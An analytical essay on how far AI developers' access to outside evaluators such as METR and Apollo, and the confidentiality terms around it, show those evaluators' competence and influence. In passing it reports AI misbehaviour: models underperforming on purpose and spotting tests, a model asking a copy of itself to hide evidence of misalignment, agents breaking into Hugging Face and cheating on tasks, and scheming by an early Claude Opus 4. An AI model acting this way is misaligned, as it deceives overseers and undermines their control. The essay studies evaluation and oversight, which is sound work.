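OpenAI also gave METR information that METR could not have obtained by testing. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said its conclusions about both models rested partly on OpenAI's assertions. For example, OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for these claims, but without them it would have had to guess whether OpenAI's staff could get much better performance from the model than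 METR could.

In its four weeks with GPT-5, METR also left a lot untested, including the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and how much the model could help someone make weapons. Anyone who heard only that METR had tested GPT-5 before release might have assumed that the tests covered both.

Access did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Less than two months after GPT-5's release, Anthropic gave Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo still found evidence that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and often recognized that it was being tested, so a short test can be useful. But it is harder for an evaluator to design new tests, repeat surprising results or fix its own mistakes in a few days than in a month.

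### What evaluators usually lack

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can fine-tune the model and examine all its internal workings.

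They find that most evaluators get black-box access, limited information that they often can't verify, and days instead of weeks to test. By their definition, even METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning was black-box, though OpenAI told METR more about the model than many evaluators learn. Deeper access would mainly reduce the chance of missing a dangerous ability. It would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could rerun their tests and know more about how the company had set up the model.

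An evaluator without early access can still test a model after its release. METR has done this with several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and lists these tests as "No company involvement". But on a commercial service, safeguards can hide what the model can do, and usage limits can prevent the evaluator from collecting enough results. The evaluator also learns of any danger only after the public has the model.

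### Why developers limit access

Security is the usual explanation. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Google supported the project. They identify seven kinds of risk from letting outsiders in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
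- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Some of these risks come with the access that evaluators most want. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A version of a model that never refuses a request is useful for finding dangerous abilities, but a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.

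According to both papers, developers could manage these risks and still give more access. RUSI proposes matching the precautions to the kind of access, for instance by limiting evaluators to what they need and setting an end date. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and a staff member who coordinates the work. These precautions take up employees' time, which gives developers a separate reason to refuse.

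A refusal on security grounds may therefore have nothing to do with the evaluator's ability, and it may also be an excuse. Charnock and colleagues include damage to a company's reputation among the risks of deeper access. A developer that mostly feared embarrassment could truthfully say it was worried about sensitive information, and outsiders would have trouble telling which concern led to the refusal.

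### Why Apollo wants to test models earlier

Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and in that time a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behavior. An evaluator can't test these with only the finished model. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

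Apollo's main example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

Apollo's own results show how hard it is to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may have suspected one without mentioning it. The drop is good news only in the first case, and more tests of the same kind would not easily show which happened.

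METR reached a similar conclusion from its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wanted to know whether further training would make such models safer or just better at evading the company's monitors. It concluded that no traditional pre-deployment test could answer this, because the answer would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

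Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, since it offers the embedded evaluations it recommends. The argument still seems right to me about internal use, but it doesn't make final tests unnecessary.

METR had the opposite problem with GPT-4, because it had access only to early versions and the released model was more capable. A thorough evaluator needs access to both the early versions and the released model.

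### Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI

The pilot that OpenAI and Apollo Research announced on November 16, 2026 will give Apollo some of this earlier access. Six Apollo evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods the company uses to align and control them or their successors. The pilot builds on joint research in which Apollo tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training and studied how models behave when they know someone is watching.

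Apollo will assess four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to their training checkpoints. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will also see relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, the monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged. OpenAI will provide computing power and researchers who can explain the material. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims.

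The terms restrict whom Apollo can talk to and what it can publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

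Apollo did secure the right to describe these limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can report which questions it could not assess, how redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR had no comparable right when it tested GPT-4.

These terms still give assessors much less access than Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the outside assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff were important because they help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

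Apollo has also complained about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the scope stayed that narrow, Apollo could not fully assess even the first claim and would have little to report on the other three. Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

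OpenAI chose three other assessors for the same program, and their terms differ. METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. The nonprofit Transluce gets six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it.

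### What access proves

Access is good evidence that a developer trusts an evaluator, because granting it is risky. It shows more trust when the evaluator could do more damage with it. Letting Apollo see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems exposes OpenAI to several of the dangers on RUSI's list, more than letting someone query a nearly finished model for a few days would.

Repeated access is also some evidence of competence, since the developer has seen the evaluator's earlier work. OpenAI accounts for 12 of the 16 entries on Apollo's list, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its staff presumably would not have kept setting up tests they considered worthless. Access after an unwelcome finding is stronger evidence. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied.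 Anthropic still gave Apollo access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September and to Claude Opus 4.6 the following February.

Apollo had early access to Opus 4.6 and tested it, but declined to give any formal assessment. A donor who counted that test as another successful partnership would be counting the access alone.

Trust and competence are harder to separate when developers choose their own evaluators. As an invented example, suppose half of the evaluators who ask for access are competent, and a developer accepts 80% of the competent ones and 20% of the others. Access then raises the probability that an evaluator is competent from 50% to 80%, and a refusal lowers it to 20%. Now suppose the developer rejects half of the competent evaluators it would have accepted, because it expects them to criticize it in public. Access then raises the probability to only 67%, and a refusal lowers it to only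 43%. A donor should therefore be cautious about rating an organization lower because no developer has given it access.

Developers also choose what evaluators test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. An evaluator whose methods suit those areas has a better chance of access than an equally good one that wants to study something else.

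The record of early access leaves out refusals. METR's and Apollo's lists show only tests that took place, so an evaluator with five partnerships may have made five requests or fifty. Evaluators who hope for access later have a reason not to disclose that they were refused. Transluce's terms improve on this because it will publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. That will reveal refusals during the pilot, but not which organizations OpenAI rejected before the pilot began.

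Access is much less direct evidence of influence, but the Apollo pilot contains one clear sign of it. On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion. Six weeks later, OpenAI's description of the pilot listed the same four in nearly the same words. Apollo evidently shaped the questions OpenAI agreed to let it study. It had less success with the terms of access, and none of this shows an effect on how OpenAI trains its models.

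It is also unclear whether evaluators brought about embedded access. Apollo had argued for it, but Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Either event might have led him to make it even if Apollo had not argued for access.

### When governments expect access

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. It recognizes three standards, which are best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes, but doesn't explain what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose a concrete meaning for each:

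| Standard in the Code | Proposed access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | Significant jumps in capability |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

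If this reading is right, a developer could sometimes comply by letting an evaluator query a model while giving the evaluator very little information. Such access would show that the developer had followed the Code, but little about its opinion of the evaluator. Access well beyond the required level would still be informative, and so would the choice of one evaluator over another, although a developer that must admit someone may prefer the most lenient candidate to the most capable.

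The United States has relied on voluntary agreements. Hurel and colleagues report that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and reached testing agreements with frontier developers. In 2025 the government refocused the center on national security. According to Forkast, the government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on June 26, 2026, under a voluntary framework that includes early access for safety tests, and the model went live on July 9.

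Developers have reasons to cooperate with a government that they don't have with a nonprofit, because a government can regulate them or buy from them. Access given to a government institute is therefore weaker evidence that developers admire its work than access given to a nonprofit. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". That collaboration may well reflect respect for the institute's researchers, but Anthropic would have reason to maintain it even if the researchers were mediocre.

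Government involvement can make early access stronger or weaker evidence that a developer values a nonprofit evaluator's expertise. A developer whose models already go to government testers can say that outsiders have examined them without inviting Apollo, so inviting Apollo as well suggests that it values Apollo's particular expertise. But when a government asks developers to bring in independent assessors, developers may invite them in order to comply. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. OpenAI would then have needed outside assessors anyway, so its choice of Apollo mainly shows that it preferred Apollo to the alternatives.

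## Do outside evaluators' findings change developers' decisions?

Outside evaluators have persuaded developers to improve their tests and explain their results more clearly. In five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, though, no evaluator clearly changed whether or when a developer released a model.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the best-documented case of a developer responding to an evaluator's advice, because both organizations published what became of METR's 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI had partly addressed.

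| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full abilities | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Information from OpenAI | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The two counts probably differ because of METR's request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists this request among the recommendations the company implemented. METR counted it as only partly addressed because OpenAI described the decision as "a holistic process" without publishing the criteria.

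METR marked six of its 17 recommendations to OpenAI as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully adopted five of those six but only three of the other 11. The overall adoption rate of about half therefore understates METR's success with the advice it considered most important.

Some of this advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test that could have affected the release. It measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert standard on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a misleading ProtocolQA score could have led OpenAI to put a model in the wrong risk category. METR asked for extra checks. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. METR confirmed several other changes by reading *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper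 on the experiments.

OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, but that version still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability and released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. METR's advice made that conclusion more reliable but did not change it. If the corrected tests had shown that the model was more dangerous, METR's advice might have stopped the release.

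OpenAI credits three outside reviewers with strengthening its tests: METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It counted 22 recommendations from them and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labeled urgent. The reviewers' lists evidently overlapped, since METR made 17 of the 22 but labeled only six urgent, which leaves five recommendations to account for the other six urgent ones. Several reviewers may therefore deserve credit for the same change.

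OpenAI might also have made some of the changes anyway. It lists a new test of laboratory troubleshooting among its responses to the reviewers. To build that test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used, other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to set a human standard. OpenAI had asked only for advice it could act on quickly, so it may well have started on this test before the reviewers asked for anything like it.

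The company also explained why it declined three urgent recommendations. It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, for example, because no other test provided the same warning. It decided against rerunning every test and scoring the best of several attempts because it expected little gain. Outsiders can judge these reasons, which is rarely possible when a developer ignores advice.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

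According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research advised the company in 2025 not to deploy an early version of the model, either publicly or internally. Apollo had tested that version and considered it unsafe because it schemed and deceived too often when deception would help it reach a goal.

Anthropic found the results alarming but attributed them largely to a fault it had already discovered. The early version followed its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, even when those instructions were harmful. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal at any cost, which would have made this fault especially visible. Anthropic reported that it had since mostly fixed the problem. In Anthropic's own tests, an improved version was about as prone to deception as earlier Claude models, and the company released Claude Opus 4 in May.

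Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned against, but this is very weak evidence of Apollo's influence. Developers routinely replace early versions before release, and Anthropic already knew that this one had a serious fault, so it would almost certainly have replaced it without hearing from Apollo.

Apollo may have made Anthropic take the fault more seriously or test the repair more carefully, but the system card doesn't establish this, because Anthropic relied on its own tests to show that the repair had worked. Apollo's influence would have been much easier to see if Anthropic had delayed the release until Apollo had tested the repaired model and withdrawn its objection.

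Apollo did affect what the public learned. Anthropic's system card included Apollo's recommendation against deploying the model, so readers could compare it with the company's response. Many companies would have been tempted to omit such a recommendation once they had repaired the model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came too late to affect the initial release of the models they covered. The reviews could only have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw a model, or to explain its risks better.

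The first review, in October 2025, was a trial. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations under the company's responsible scaling policy. It covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which the policy would require such a report, so Anthropic (2025) wrote that it was not yet "load-bearing". No decision depended on whether METR agreed with the report.

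METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," though it considered parts of the argument weak. Anthropic's tests might have missed misbehavior because the model could recognize them as tests. The main evidence about the limits of the model's independent abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new skills reliably.

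METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A pre-release reviewer would not have had that evidence. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that it would have endorsed the release in advance.

Anthropic sent METR one version of the report on February 11 and a revised one on March 3, and METR expected similar changes in the public version. METR's criticism probably contributed to the revisions, but Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team was also reviewing the report and may have asked for some of the same changes.

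Anthropic also changed METR's mind in this exchange. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR was concerned that the tasks used to train the model might reward it for seeking power. After Anthropic privately described further checks, METR downgraded this from a significant issue to a minor one. It also dropped another minor objection.

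Reviewers should change their minds when they get better evidence, but Anthropic did not put this evidence in its report. It also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors. A donor who counts the objections left at the end of a review will miss both kinds of exchange.

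METR's next review, in May, was harsher about automated research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's claim of very low risk if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the claim because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research.

METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and again expected Anthropic to revise its report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took the expected revisions into account but still considered the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic was apparently willing to make some corrections but not to do everything METR thought a convincing case needed.

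In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted. METR had questioned the evidence for the earlier rating, which may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic also had newer models to assess by then and might have raised the rating because of them alone. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on October 20 and November 5, about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out.

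### Joint research on scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published a study of whether training could make models scheme less. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read principles against such behavior and reason about them before acting. Then they tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training.

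After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models still had some rare but serious failures.

The true improvement may also be smaller. The models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the models recognized a test, though the researchers could not determine how much.

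Joint research influences a developer differently from a review. A reviewer responds to something the developer has already done, so an outsider can compare the developer's plans before and after the advice. Apollo and OpenAI designed their study together, so there is no earlier version to compare. OpenAI had also agreed to investigate scheming before there were any findings that could have influenced that decision.

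A donor judging Apollo's influence would need to know whether OpenAI would have done similar research without it. OpenAI had already developed the study's training method, deliberative alignment, and used it to make models follow safety rules. Apollo's most plausible contribution was getting OpenAI to apply the method to scheming sooner, or test the results more thoroughly, than it would have alone. The study was an experiment, so it doesn't show that OpenAI changed how it trains the models it releases.

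Working with a developer can give an evaluator more influence over methods but also make it somewhat less independent. Apollo has a stake in the success of a technique it helped to study, while METR had no such stake in Anthropic's staff survey. Apollo and OpenAI did, however, report the main reason to doubt their own result.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had strong reasons to change its practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whatever outside investigators found. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to analyze the incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

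According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh. The terms excluded how the agents had acquired their behavior in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and what the company planned to do next. METR's task was therefore to explain what the agents had done and why, not to judge OpenAI's response.

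The day before reaching this agreement, METR published what it thought a thorough investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists four main kinds of access. METR got one of them in full and two in part.

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents |
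| Complete records of the agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar behavior | None, as training was outside the scope |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

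METR's clearest influence was on the investigation itself. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first selected about 80 transcripts. METR asked for more and received about 200. On August 3, METR proposed a much broader set but offered to continue without it if it could tell readers what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts.

Four days later, METR reported to OpenAI that those transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the attack-related activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated the share at about 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them most of the rest.

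Here METR made a specific finding, OpenAI checked it, and OpenAI then did something it had earlier declined to do. This sequence is good evidence that METR caused the change, though OpenAI also had a reason to avoid publication of a report describing such a large gap.

The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI's new safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced stronger isolation for its test systems, tighter limits on internet access and wider monitoring of models' reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

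OpenAI attributed these changes to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. It mentioned METR's report but did not credit METR with any of the changes. On August 18, eight days before METR published its findings, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already changed several safety practices. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the same announcement, which included stricter isolation and the slower pace of testing.

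METR could still have influenced OpenAI despite these dates, because it had been sending OpenAI private drafts since August 1. The content of the changes doesn't settle the question either. METR concluded that impossible test tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken. But OpenAI had reached the same conclusion from its own data, which showed that 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed with one another were ones its models had never solved.

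OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes without METR. It had been publicly embarrassed, its own systems had been compromised, and it had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of the attack. METR may have helped OpenAI explain the agents' behavior more precisely, since OpenAI's incident report drew partly on METR's work.

OpenAI's internal failures also suggest that an outside evaluator's warning could have little effect if it reaches only the researchers who arranged the test. One OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the misbehavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of those signs.

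OpenAI later allowed outsiders to examine some of the safeguards that this investigation had excluded. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Because these vulnerabilities are specific problems that OpenAI can repair, its response to them will be better evidence of influence than the general improvements it announced in August.

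### Changes to documents, tests and releases

Evaluators have had the most visible effect on documents and tests, partly because developers asked for help with those.

| Case | When the evaluator reported | Effect on documents | Effect on tests or research | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review | Before release | Clearer account of the tests | Several specific improvements | None visible |
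| Claude Opus 4 advice | Before release, on an early version | Anthropic published the advice | Unclear | Anthropic replaced the version, probably for its own reasons |
| Reviews of risk reports | After the main releases | Some revisions, probably influenced by METR | Recommendations, with no clear effect yet | None visible |
| Anti-scheming study | During joint research | Joint publication | New experiments on training and testing | None visible |
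| Hugging Face investigation | After the incident | Contributed to OpenAI's own account | Fuller data for the investigation | Not applicable to the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release |

A developer gives up little by correcting a report, and better tests help it understand its own product. Delaying a release is a much bigger sacrifice, so a delay that a developer attributed to an evaluator's finding would be stronger evidence of influence than any of the revisions in these cases.

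Five cases are too few to show that evaluators never affect releases. Only Apollo explicitly advised on deployment, and its advice was about a version that Anthropic was already repairing. A finding might also make a model safer without delaying its release if the developer fixes the problem quickly enough, as some reportedly did after government testers found faults in their models.

Outsiders could more easily tell whether evaluators' findings affected a release if developers made if-then commitments precise enough to check. The clear criteria that METR requested for gpt-oss would have been a step toward such commitments.

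## How much influence do confidentiality agreements hide?

Outsiders can't tell how much influence confidentiality agreements hide, because the agreements also hide advice that developers ignored. These contracts limit what an organization may say about a developer, the developer's models or its own dealings with the developer, so they can make an evaluator look much more or much less influential than it is.

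### What an agreement can cover

Before a model's release, an agreement can stop an evaluator from revealing its test results, or even that the model exists. It can also cover the evaluator's advice, the developer's response, and the relationship between them, including who pays for the work. OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, was secret at first. Some agreements give the evaluator no right to publish without approval, or no right to publish at all, as when METR tested GPT-4. A right of approval is especially powerful because the developer can use it to block statements that no other clause forbids.

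In February 2026, METR described its policy for protecting confidential information. The policy has six levels of secrecy, ranging from public information to information that only a few people inside METR can see. It covers METR's access to unreleased models, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. However, METR names its main partners and many of its donors on its website.

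At METR's strictest confidentiality level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's model they are testing, what it can do and when the tests will happen. They call the model by an animal name, such as "playful-panda", and its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

METR gives new staff mock interviews to practice handling sensitive questions, and warns them about easy mistakes. One is putting sensitive information in the name of a calendar event, which may appear on the display outside a meeting room. A less obvious one is telling somebody that METR does not have access to a model. If staff denied having access whenever they truthfully could and declined to comment otherwise, declining to comment would reveal that METR had access, so they have to give the same answer in both cases.

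A donor can't learn anything from that answer, because METR is equally likely to give it whether or not it has access. An organization's claim to have influence it can't discuss is only slightly better evidence. The claim is useful to the extent that an organization without influence would be less willing to make it.

The policy also requires staff to base their comments about developers only on public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no developer has a model close to some level of ability, because that could reveal what they know about unreleased models. A METR employee who privately knows that a company rejected important advice therefore can't mention it to a donor in conversation.

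### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR gave an unusually frank account of its publication terms in the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of over 300 pages. After METR finished the private reports, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

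The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response, to correct details or add information. This was progress, because some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval.

However, a company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left after seeing an unflattering private report. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was.

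Companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgment subjective. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note.

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it was less willing to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

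METR stands by its conclusions and says that no redacted information was important to them, except where the text notes otherwise. It also says the unflattering claims it dropped were weak and marginal. METR considered the project an excellent step toward outside assessments that others could repeat, but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

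These are decent reasons to trust the report's broad conclusions, although readers have to take METR's word for them. An evaluator that needs to please companies would normally lean toward reassuring findings, so METR's warning that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is somewhat easier to trust than its reassurance that they couldn't have made one highly robust.

The confidentiality terms are a bigger problem for a donor who wants to know whether METR influenced anyone. If METR gave Meta a private report, for example, outsiders would probably never learn whether it persuaded Meta to repair a safeguard or whether Meta read it and did nothing.

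A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. That was probably true in the spring. In September, as Anthropic notes, companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so they now need at least one, though they can still replace an evaluator who annoys them.

### How secrecy distorts the record

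Suppose an evaluator gives a developer 20 recommendations. The developer accepts six and rejects 14, but the public learns of only five acceptances and one rejection.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Recommendations the public knows about | 5 | 1 | 83% |

The error doesn't come from the amount of secrecy. If the public had heard about exactly half of each group, it would know of three acceptances and seven rejections, and the apparent rate would still be 30%. The error comes from the difference between the two groups:

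apparent odds of acceptance = true odds × (share of acceptances made public ÷ share of rejections made public)

Here the true odds of acceptance were 6 to 14. The public learned of 5 of the 6 acceptances but only 1 of the 14 rejections, so acceptances were almost 12 times as likely to become public. Judged from the public cases alone, the odds were 5 to 1.

Confidentiality can hide rejected recommendations more often than accepted ones, even if everyone involved is honest. A developer that accepts a recommendation often makes an improvement it is happy to describe. When it rejects one, the weakness may still be there, and publishing the advice could help an attacker. Security can therefore be a legitimate reason to hide failures that a donor needs to know about. Concern for reputation adds to the bias, since the developer doesn't want to look careless and an evaluator that is raising money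 doesn't want to look ignored.

METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests largely avoids this problem because METR published the outcome of all 17 recommendations. Its acceptance rate of about half, though lower, is therefore much more informative than the 83% rate.

Confidentiality agreements can also hide real influence. Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in an unannounced model, and the developer abandons the model as a result. Because the agreement covers the model's existence, the evaluator can't even reveal that it tested something. Outsiders would notice at most a longer wait for the developer's next release. A donor would give the evaluator no credit for what may be its most valuable work, and might instead fund a rival that publishes a lot but doesn't influence developers.

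An evaluator might gain influence by giving up publicity, if managers find it easier to admit a mistake in private. But a donor can't assume that an evaluator with little public record is being discreet.

### The reasons for secrecy

Security is a serious reason for confidentiality, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its infrastructure, including an unsuccessful attempt to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive either time, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

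Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of the company's research speed because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Even people who care only about safety have some reason to accept this, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare.

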